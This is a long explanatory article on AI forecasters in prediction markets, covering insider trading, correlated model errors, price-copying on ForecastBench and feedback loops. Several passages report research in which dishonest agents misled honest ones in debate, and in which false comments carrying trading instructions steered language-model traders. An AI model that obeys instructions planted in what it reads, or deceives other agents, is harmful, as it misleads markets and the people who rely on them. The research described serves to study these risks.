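The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't reflect all available information if collecting it costs money. If prices were always right, traders who paid for research could never earn back the cost, so nobody would do the research and prices would stop being right. Some mispricing therefore has to remain so that traders can recover what they spend on research.

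Suppose a trader must buy 2,000 contracts to raise the price by one cent. If she corrects an error of *m* cents, she buys 2,000 × *m* contracts and gains an average of *m*/2 cents on each, so she makes 10 × *m*² dollars before fees. If her research costs $500, she earns that back only when the error is more than about 7 cents. Alexander paid $8 for a five-minute forecast from one company's AI system. If her research cost that little, she would earn it back on any error above about 0.9 cents.

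This is the best argument that AI traders should make prices more accurate, especially in small markets where a person's time costs more than the possible profit. Some error would remain even with cheap research, because traders can't profit from correcting errors too small to cover fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. The argument assumes that the cheap forecast is more accurate than the market price.

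Automation can weaken the incentive to do expensive research. If a journalist spends a month investigating a company and starts buying, programs that detect her orders can buy alongside her and raise the price before she has finished. Her profit falls even though her information was correct, and next time she may not bother. Evidence from financial markets points to both benefits and harms, which may occur together. Galanis cites studies in which algorithmic trading improved liquidity and helped prices absorb information, but also a 2018 study by Brian Weller, which found that algorithmic trading can reduce the amount of information traders gather, so that prices reflect less about the underlying business.

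The same could happen in prediction markets, but stocks are an imperfect comparison. Companies publish regular reports and analysts study them, whereas the only research on many event contracts may be what a few traders do themselves.

### What people with private knowledge add

A model that reads public text can find facts others have overlooked and combine them more carefully, but it can't learn of a decision that nobody has published. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, the stock-trading agents earned as much without headlines as with them, and when they chose the right kind of news, it came too late to profit from. Public news is most useful in markets that few people follow, where the price may not yet reflect it.

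Insiders can supply the missing information. In the hours before American and Israeli forces struck Iran in February 2026, six new Polymarket wallets bought Yes contracts for as little as 10 cents and made about $1.2 million, according to *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026). The paper's other suspected cases of insider trading include bets on Google's annual search rankings and several OpenAI product launches. Most of the documented cases involve contracts on whether something will happen by a certain date, so knowing the timing is enough to profit.

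The total profit from insider trading is uncertain. Nechepurenko cites an estimate by Mitts and Ofir of $143 million in suspicious profits over two years, from trades that won 69.9 percent of the time. But they counted profitability as one sign of suspicious trading, so their method would tend to select winners even if nobody had inside information. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes 152 wallets that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found betting on military markets. They won 97.2 percent of the time on average and made $8 million. The group looked for large bets at odds of 35 percent or less, so luck alone would have produced a win rate of about a third at most, unless the selection left out losing wallets.

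Other traders can learn from these bets without having the inside information themselves. After one such wallet bet on American military action in Iran, two others copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000, and the group says bots also appear to copy large trades. Copying gets the insider's information into the price faster. It also requires the kind of inference Galanis tested, because a trader has to judge whether a large buyer knows something or is merely confident.

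This information often arrives late for outsiders who want a forecast. A price that jumps a few hours before an attack is more accurate for those hours, but was little help the week before. The jump can also warn the target. Market makers who lose money to insiders also have a reason to quote worse prices or leave the market.

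## Do AI forecasters make the same mistakes?

AI forecasters share many of their mistakes, so a group of them carries much less information than its size suggests. Copies of one model make the most similar mistakes, but models from different companies also tend to be wrong on the same questions. Human experts share errors too, and it is unclear how much more AI forecasters do. Combining different models helps, though probably not when they have all read the same false report.

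### Why averaging works only when errors differ

Suppose two forecasters estimate a country's inflation rate, which turns out to be 3.0 percent. If one says 2.6 and the other says 3.4, their average is exactly right. If both say 3.4, averaging doesn't reduce the error, and adding ten more forecasters who think the same way wouldn't either.

How much averaging helps depends on the error correlation, *r*, which is 0 when forecasters' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Suppose *N* forecasters' errors all have the same variance, σ², and every pair of forecasters has the same correlation. The error of their average forecast then has a variance of:

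σ² × (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N

Averaging *n* independent forecasters would give a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.7 count as about 1.4 independent forecasters (10/7.3), and ten with a correlation of 0.4 count as about 2.2 (10/4.6). As *N* grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so a group of any size counts as at most about 1.4 forecasters at 0.7 and 2.5 at 0.4. At 0.7, the tenth forecaster adds less than 0.01 to the effective number. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

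The formula doesn't account for errors that are the same on every question. If every forecaster overstates every probability by 10 points, their average is also 10 points too high, but the correlation is unaffected because it depends only on how errors vary between questions.

A group can also become less accurate even when each member becomes more accurate. If three analysts are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. If all three switch to one model that is right 75 percent of the time, each analyst improves, but they all make the same errors, so the majority is right only 75 percent of the time.

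Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a related result about hiring. Two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the algorithm's next choice instead of judging the remaining candidates independently. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

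The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since both firms then hire from a nearly perfect list. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also gives an upper limit for the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that the risk there does not seem serious.

### A market of ten copies

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested a market in which every trader was the same model. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, traded with an automatic market maker that used the logarithmic scoring rule. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and each offered the correct answer and one wrong one. Each agent saw the current price, chose an answer and stated its confidence, then bought if its confidence was above the price. The agents started with $100 each,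 traded for three rounds on each question and kept their winnings from one question to the next.

The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten of them counted as about 1.4. All ten were right together or wrong together far more often than independent agents would have been. Adding agents made no clear difference:

| Agents | Market accuracy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no market) | 70.2% | 1.00 |
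| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

The markets look slightly worse than a single agent, but the differences are within the margin of error.

Begin and colleagues then had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM) answer separately, without a market. Copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.40. These agents could not see a price, so most of the correlation must come from the models themselves rather than from following the market.

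In another version, some agents were told to work out the truth and bet against it. The market was 67.6 percent accurate with one dishonest agent out of ten and 59.6 percent accurate with nine. Begin and colleagues compared this with a debate, in which agents read one another's arguments before answering. The debate was more accurate than the market with one dishonest agent (74.0 percent) but less accurate with nine (44.0 percent). Dishonest agents could persuade honest ones with misleading arguments in the debate, but they lost money on misleading trades in the market.

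In a final test, the dishonest agents skipped a bet whenever the price of the correct answer was above 65 cents. Accuracy with nine dishonest agents rose to 75.2 percent, higher than in the all-honest markets above. Begin and colleagues see this as evidence that the cost of moving a confident market deters manipulators. But the software forced the agents to skip these bets, using a rule that depended on the correct answer. Dishonest agents therefore held back when the market was right and kept trading when it was wrong, which could have raised accuracy by itself.

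None of this involved forecasting. TruthfulQA's questions have known answers, and its designers chose them to test for misconceptions that models learn from their training text, so shared errors are probably more common there than on ordinary questions. The market agents were far weaker than the models behind leading forecasting bots, and they couldn't look anything up.

### Measurements on real forecasting questions

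Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, without a news search. The error was the forecast minus the outcome. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models probably knew already made almost no difference. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for any number of such models.)

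Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range taken from earlier research. This is an unreliable guide to how much more alike models are than people, because the human figure doesn't come from the same questions. Part of the 0.77 also comes from chance, which affects every forecaster. If two forecasters give an event a 70 percent probability and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7, even if that probability was right.

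This effect can be large. Suppose every event is a coin flip, and two forecasters' estimates scatter independently around 50 percent, typically by 20 points. The forecasters share no mistakes, but their errors have a correlation of 0.86. The variance of a coin flip is 0.25 and the variance of each forecaster's estimates is 0.04, so the correlation is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04).

The Metaculus crowd's Brier score on the same questions was 0.084, which suggests that unavoidable chance made up at most about half of the models' error variance of 0.16. A rough correction that removes this share would lower the correlation from 0.77 to about 0.5, making the three models equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Some of the remaining correlation would come from recent news that the crowd had and the models did not.

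Human experts also share errors. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, studied economists' forecasts in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The economists' average forecast was only moderately better than their individual forecasts, whereas the average of a simulated crowd of unbiased forecasters beat most of its members almost every time.

Looking at the distance between forecasts avoids the problem of chance. For any group and any outcome:

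(average forecast − outcome)² = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the average forecast

For example, if two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 and it happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their average forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. The gain of 0.01 is the squared distance of each forecast from 0.7, and it would have been the same if the event hadn't happened. Forecasters who always agree therefore gain nothing from averaging. But more disagreement doesn't always make the average forecast better, because adding a bad forecaster increases both the distance and the average error.

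In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) from the forecasting company Mantic measured how far apart stronger models' forecasts are. They gave five models the same research on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's. Grok 4 and an open model that Mantic had trained for forecasting differed more.

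The researchers then tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from Mantic's model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Scores ran from 0 for always answering 50 percent to 100 for perfect foresight. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out lowered the best score by 1.7 points. Leaving out Mantic's model lowered it by 0.6 points, and leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other.

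These differences are small, and the study gives no margins of error. It also used the same questions to choose the best team and to score it. Giving every model the same research may have made the forecasts more alike than those of bots that do their own searches.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered questions from Manifold without searching for news. On 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, a simple average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent.

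A formula that weighted the models by their results on 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), but the weights were almost unrelated to accuracy (−0.08). Nine models had negative weights, so the formula lowered its forecast when one of them gave an event a high probability. With only fifteen models, a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance, and a score of 0.241 is hardly better than answering 50 percent to every question.

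Bots that do their own research seem to differ enough that combining their forecasts can improve accuracy. On Metaculus, small teams of top bots beat the best single bot, though the team of all 274 did poorly. None of these studies reports error correlations for the leading models of late 2026.

### Where the shared errors come from

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, which includes people's misjudgments. Spiro compared the average errors of models and of the Metaculus crowd across five topics. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns of error had a correlation of 0.87, and both the models and the crowd overstated the chances of technology events by 25 percentage points. If the models inherited this bias, bots and a human crowd could agree because they share a misconception. The evidence is thin, though, because only 16 of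 those questions concerned technology and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

People could also pick up errors from the models. Spiro tested this with 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but no more than would be expected from forecasts that were moving toward the truth. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence as small as the one estimated.

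Different brands can also sell much the same model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. On the other, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced link between them.

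Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Random guessing is a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key could also make good models look more alike than they are. If the key marks the right answer as wrong, the best models will agree on it, and that agreement will count as a shared error.

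Preference training may be another cause. During this stage, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and the model is trained to give more answers like the preferred ones. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after direct preference optimization, a common method. The table lists model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
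|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton result is the least reliable, because the earlier version did little better than guessing, and random guesses don't correlate. The two Tulu results are stronger evidence that this training leads copies of a model to make the same mistakes.

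They do not show that it makes different companies' models more alike, because Begin and colleagues compared each model only with copies of itself. If a model answers more consistently, its copies will be more correlated even if its answers are no closer to those of rival models. For example, raising the randomness setting from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation among Llama copies from 0.85 to 0.54, with little change in accuracy. Consistency may also be useful, since the larger Tulu model became ten points more accurate.

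Bots can also make the same errors because they read the same news. If several of them use the same search service, one inaccurate article can mislead them all, even if their models have little in common.

### When agreement helps and when it harms

Traders who agree can correct a price quickly if their information is accurate. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in one stock whose true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the others were "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The copies saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value.

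The price stayed closer to the true value when the models made up more of the market. When the value jumped to $120, all the models identified the stock as underpriced and bought it. Without noise traders, the gap between price and value averaged $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model.

Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to what every model read in each round, all claiming that the value estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. The gap now grew as the models' share rose. In a market made up entirely of models, it was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders. When the comments had been mixed and uninformative, every order had pushed the price toward the true value. With the false comments, the share of orders that did so fell to 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

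The same could happen in a prediction market. If bots all read a report that a candidate has withdrawn from a race, they will bring the candidate's price down within moments, whether or not the report is true. If it is false, their agreement will still make the new price look well supported.

The simulation probably exaggerates the danger. The false comments included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether the models would follow them. The market also had no trader with independent knowledge who could profit by betting against the models. A real market might have one, but that trader would need enough money to outweigh the models' trades.

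In a separate test, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and value, and compared what was left. These remainders were more alike among more capable models, and coming from the same company made no detectable difference. Averaging even an unlimited number of models would have cut the variance only from 0.021 to 0.010, about as much as averaging two independent ones. The seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the link with capability is less certain than the study's statistics suggest.

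Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of correlated failures. Their conclusion is plausible when every model reads the same false comments, but each simulated market used only one model, so they did not test a mix of models.

### Which remedies worked

Begin and colleagues tried three ways to make ten agents' errors more independent: varying how random their answers were, assigning them roles such as skeptic or subject expert, and using different model families.

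| Agents | Error correlation | Effective number | Market accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.60 | 1.6 | 70.4% |
| Varied randomness | 0.45 | 2.0 | 66.0% |
| Assigned roles | 0.44 | 2.1 | 73.2% |
| Different families | 0.40 | 2.2 | not given |

Assigning roles reduced the correlation, but the rise in accuracy was within the margin of error. Metaculus ran two small trials and found little or no benefit from giving forecasting agents different personalities.

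The figure for different families applies only if no two agents use the same model. In a team of five Llama agents and five Qwen agents, 20 of the 45 pairs would use the same model. The average correlation would be about 0.49, and the ten agents would count as about 1.9 independent agents. This is better than ten copies of one model, but a team needs many dissimilar models to raise that number much further.

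Begin and colleagues show that a mix of different models does better than copies of one model. Ross and colleagues' results are compatible with this, but suggest that once the models differ, choosing them from different companies adds little. A bot maker therefore has to measure which models differ, because brand is a poor predictor of that.

The most promising remedy on real forecasting questions is to train a model for forecasting. Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, this raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, which matched the best general models in the comparison, but its forecasts still differed from theirs. Aitchison and colleagues found that combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over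 the better of the two, while adding the trained model gained about 2.7.

Some bot makers already choose models whose forecasts differ from one another. The developer of nostreambot, which came ninth in Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, added Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with those of other models. This can improve a single bot, but if most developers add the same model, their bots will become more alike.

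Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor the effective number of forecasters and consider requiring traders to disclose which models they use. Metaculus could calculate error correlations from the forecasts bots submit. Kalshi and Polymarket would find this harder, because a trade doesn't reveal the trader's full forecast or which model produced it.

Giving agents different evidence can also help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes research in which agents with separate evidence were less likely to herd, and revised their forecasts more, than agents that all saw the same material. It also reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model. Separate evidence is the most direct protection against a false report, because only some of the agents would see the report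 before making their first forecasts.

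## How far do AI forecasts repeat the market price?

Many AI forecasters see a market price before they forecast, and for simple systems that price accounts for nearly all their accuracy. Systems that do their own research can add information the price lacks, but none has clearly been more accurate than the price on a large set of questions. If AI traders also come to set prices, forecasts and prices will be partly based on each other, and mistakes in either will take longer to correct.

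### A price in the prompt

Market questions make up half of ForecastBench, which counts crowd forecasts from Metaculus and RAND as market prices. On these questions, entrants to the Tournament leaderboard receive the source site's probability, which is usually about ten days old by the deadline. Models on the Baseline leaderboard, which have no tools, don't receive it.

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 led every other language model on market questions, including several newer ones. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a Forecasting Research Institute post by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, attributes this lead to how closely GPT-4.5 followed the market prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

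Two good forecasters who know the same facts will tend to agree, so a high correlation between AI forecasts and market prices doesn't prove copying. Better evidence comes from ForecastBench's own models, which answer identical questions with and without the price. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs from 30 runs, using the benchmark's index, on which always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and 29 of the 30 runs improved. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, slightly better than the models' median with the price.

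### The copier line

Dominus calls the score for submitting the shown price the "copier line". It follows from how ForecastBench scores market questions:

index = 100 × (1 − √(F − M + C))

Here *F* is the forecaster's Brier score, *M* is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due, and *C* is the market's average Brier score over all questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. A forecaster who submitted the due-date price would have *F* equal to *M* and score 72.3. The price in the prompt was ten days older and its Brier score was 0.0076 worse, so a forecaster who copied it would score 70.9. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored 70.9 or lower.

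Dominus then tested 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, about 13 would have appeared significantly better by luck even if all 527 had been exactly as good as the market.

Two forecasters came close. Their results would be significant if each were the only one tested:

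| Forecaster | Brier score minus the market's | 95% interval | p-value | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 | 75.6 |

Dominus argues that testing only Cassi and the Superforecasters is fair because the institute and Good Judgment had publicly singled them out weeks earlier. This argument is stronger for the Superforecasters, because the benchmark was designed to compare them with AI. The institute singled out Cassi because it scored high on the same leaderboard, so selection still makes Cassi's p-value too low.

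The Superforecasters also saw the market price, which appeared with all 90 market questions in their 2024 round. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their lead over the market, too, therefore measures how much they improved on a price they could see.

The test compared the 442 entries with the market price on the due date, which was more accurate than the price in their prompts. Dominus describes them as worse than the price in their prompts, but an entry that copied that price exactly would have scored 0.0076 worse than the due-date price and could have been among the 442. The count therefore shows how few entries matched the best price available on the day, not how many did worse than the price they were given.

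Dominus is a pseudonym, so readers can't judge the author's expertise or interests. The institute's posts confirm the facts Dominus starts from, including GPT-4.5's copying, the age of the price, the use of the market's Brier score to adjust for difficulty, and Cassi's lead over the Superforecasters on market questions. The count of 442 is Dominus's own calculation from public forecast files and published code.

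It is unclear how many other entrants copy the market price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* suggests that some fetch live prices just before they submit. Dominus found anonymous entries near the top of the leaderboard whose forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price on 41 to 67 percent of questions. But half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100 percent, where any sensible forecaster would be close to the market price.

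### Measuring what a forecast adds

A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested this at the investment firm Bridgewater. Their system runs several agents that search the news separately, and a supervisor agent then searches further to settle their disagreements.

The researchers took 322 actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology and asked AIA Forecaster for a forecast at five dates in each, 1,610 questions in total. AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. The most accurate weighted average of the two gave AIA Forecaster a weight of 0.33 and the market 0.67, and it scored 0.106 on questions not used to fit the weights. The 95 percent interval for AIA Forecaster's weight, 0.12 to 0.47, excludes zero.

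The earlier formula for the gain from averaging can be extended to unequal weights. Let *F* and *M* be the Brier scores of the forecast and the price, *D* the average squared distance between them, and *w* the weight on the forecast:

combined Brier score = wF + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D

best weight = 1/2 − (F − M)/(2D)

Combining a less accurate forecast with the price can therefore improve on the price alone whenever *D* is larger than *F* − *M*. In Bridgewater's test, *F* − *M* was 0.015, and the combined score implies that *D* was about 0.044, so the forecast and the price typically differed by about 21 percentage points. With these numbers, the second formula gives the forecast a weight of 0.33, which matches the researchers' result. GPT-4.5 usually stayed within a percentage point of the price, so *D* would be close to zero and averaging its forecast with the price would change almost nothing.

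The improvement over the market was about 4 percent, and it is less certain than it would be with 1,610 independent questions, because the five questions from each market had the same outcome. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 against the market's 0.097. Averaging its forecasts with the price brought no further gain, which is unsurprising because this version had already seen the price. Without the price, the system scored 0.085. On 64 live markets with prices withheld, it scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

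Other studies also find that models and markets make partly different mistakes. In *TimeSeek* (2026), the correlations between the size of the models' errors and the size of the market's errors were only 0.19 to 0.41. The models did best relative to the market when its price was near 50 percent, and Dominus found the same pattern on ForecastBench. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that combining a model's forecast with the market price improved predictions of which words executives would use on earnings calls.

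*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from the forecasting firm Vaticinus, is more negative. It predicts outcomes from the price alone, then adds the model's forecast and measures how much this raises the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Adding even a useless forecast improves the fit by chance, by an average of 1/(2*N*) with *N* questions, so the study subtracts that amount. Over 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, models added about 0.001, equivalent to 0.1 points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale. Newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters added about 0.09, or 9 points, in the one round for which their forecasts are public.

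This is consistent with Bridgewater's result, because most of the models had done no research. Outside teams' systems, many of which search the web, added 0.004 on average, but almost nothing if their best round is excluded.

The Superforecasters' advantage is probably smaller than 9 points. The study gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on their questions, while Dominus gives it 0.100 on almost the same ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that the study used the ten-day-old price. If so, part of what the Superforecasters seemed to add was ten days of news.

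### Newer systems and the Federal Reserve test

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) found that research matters more than the choice of model. Without search, all eight models scored 1.8 to 10.8 index points below the market, and only search closed the gap. Search tended to help a model more when it read more pages (a correlation of 0.83), while the model's accuracy without tools was a poor guide to how much search would help. The models that Douven tested without search had Brier scores 1.6 to 2.6 times that of the Manifold price on the date their training data ended.

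*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents that can search still depend on the market price, using 265 Polymarket questions priced between 10 and 90 percent. When the agents could see the price, their Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, around the market's 0.189, and none reliably beat the market. Hiding the price worsened the scores of four large commercial models by 0.055 to 0.075 and those of a small open model by about 0.04.

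A ranking of AI forecasters can therefore change depending on which of them are shown the price. Afifi and colleagues report that, with the price hidden, their trained version of the small model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25, slightly better than both, so the trained model's lead is little evidence of forecasting skill. Stronger models than these were also available by late 2026.

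In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) gave the market price to an agent that keeps a running summary of its evidence and its current probability. On 200 market questions, the agent scored 2.3 index points above the price, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other systems that received the price, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, scored slightly below the price on 100 questions each.

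In the Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions, the AI system only matched the market, and Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reaches the same conclusion about interest-rate forecasts. But the system's forecasts were not independent of the market. According to Good Judgment, its explanation for the April 2026 meeting included the words "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from interest-rate futures, as its starting points. A forecaster that starts from the market price and adjusts it only slightly will usually do about as well as the market.

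Superforecasters seem to have done better by disagreeing with the market. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that a Financial Times article found them 30 percent more accurate than futures on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment also cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures swung toward an end to rate rises but its forecasters correctly kept their forecast. An AI system anchored to futures would have shifted with the market. Good Judgment chose these examples itself, and they cover few decisions.

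### When bots read the price and also set it

*Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes AI portfolio managers and trading programs that routinely look up prediction-market prices before deciding what to buy. In Galanis's laboratory markets, each AI trader's prompt included past prices. When such programs trade in the market whose prices they read, the current price affects their forecasts, which then affect later prices.

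A hypothetical example shows what this can do. Suppose AI forecasts put a weight of 0.9 on the last price and 0.1 on the AI systems' own research. The next price puts 0.8 on the AI forecasts and 0.2 on a human signal, meaning what people have learned for themselves:

AI forecast = 0.9 × last price + 0.1 × AI research

next price = 0.8 × AI forecast + 0.2 × human signal

Substituting the first line into the second gives:

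next price = 0.72 × last price + 0.08 × AI research + 0.20 × human signal

A false price keeps 72 percent of its error each round. Once the price stops changing, the last price and the next price are equal, so:

settled price = (0.08 × AI research + 0.20 × human signal)/0.28

The human signal makes up about 71 percent of the settled price, and AI research makes up 29 percent. People directly determine only a fifth of each new price, but they supply most of the information because the AI forecasts mainly repeat earlier prices.

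Suppose people put the chance of an event at 40 percent and AI research supports the same estimate, but a false report has pushed the market price to 60 percent. The table shows how many percentage points of error remain. The last two columns include no human signal, so the next price equals the AI forecast.

| Rounds | With a human signal | AI research only | No human signal or research |
|---|---|---|---|
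| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 14.4 | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 11.8 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 20.0 |
| 20 | under 0.1 | 2.4 | 20.0 |

Without people, the price keeps 90 percent of its error each round and eventually settles at the estimate from the AI systems' research. If that estimate is wrong by 10 points, perhaps because the models share an error from training, the settled price is also wrong by 10 points, compared with about 3 with the human signal. If the AI systems do no research either, nothing corrects the price, so it stays wherever it started.

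The loop also brings forecasts and prices close together when the evidence behind them differs. If people's information points to 40 percent and AI research points to 60, the price settles at 45.7 and the AI forecast at 47.1. An outsider who sees the 1.4-point gap might think each number confirms the other, although the evidence differs by 20 points.

Real markets probably depend much less on AI than this. In Bitquery's count of Polymarket trades, machine-run wallets accounted for about 16 percent of the money traded more than a week before settlement. If AI forecasts had a weight of 0.16 instead of 0.8, a false price would keep about 14 percent of its error each round, and the human signal would have a 98 percent weight in the settled price. This is a rough guide, because a share of the money isn't the same as influence on the price, and many machine-run wallets don't use AI.

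The example also treats a forecast as if it moved the price directly, but on an exchange only orders do. A trader whose forecast equals the price has no reason to buy or sell, so traders who only copy the price don't move it. Partial copying can also keep a trader from correcting the price. If the price is 60 cents and an AI trader's own research says 40, a forecast that gives the price a weight of 0.9 comes out at 58. The 2-cent difference may not cover the trading fee and the gap between the buying and selling prices, in which case the trader doesn't trade and its research doesn't affect the price.

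Market makers that set their quotes around the last trade can actively keep a wrong price in place. On a forecasting platform, copied forecasts affect the community prediction without any trading, because each one enters the median. If fifty bots copied the community prediction, it would stay near its old value even if thirty people had changed their minds.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates an election market in which traders adjust their estimates toward the price. When the price is close to the truth, this herding quickly corrects traders' private mistakes. But after a shock makes the price wrong, strong herding feeds the error back into their estimates, and under some settings the price can swing back and forth.

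### Information cascades

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades, in which sensible people stop using their own information. Suppose people choose between A and B one after another. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three, and each sees the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. If the first two people choose A, the third should also choose A even if her own clue points to B, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third person's choice and faces the same decision, so everyone afterward chooses A.

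If people follow their own clue whenever the evidence is tied, the group ends up in the wrong cascade one time in five, however many people join it. The first two clues are both right four times in nine and both wrong once in nine, and otherwise the process starts again. A majority vote of 100 people who each followed their own clue would almost never be wrong.

Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed in 1998 that markets have some protection against this. Each purchase in a market raises the price, whereas the cost of choosing A in the cascade is fixed. A trader whose clue points the other way can therefore profit by selling, and her sale reveals her information to the others.

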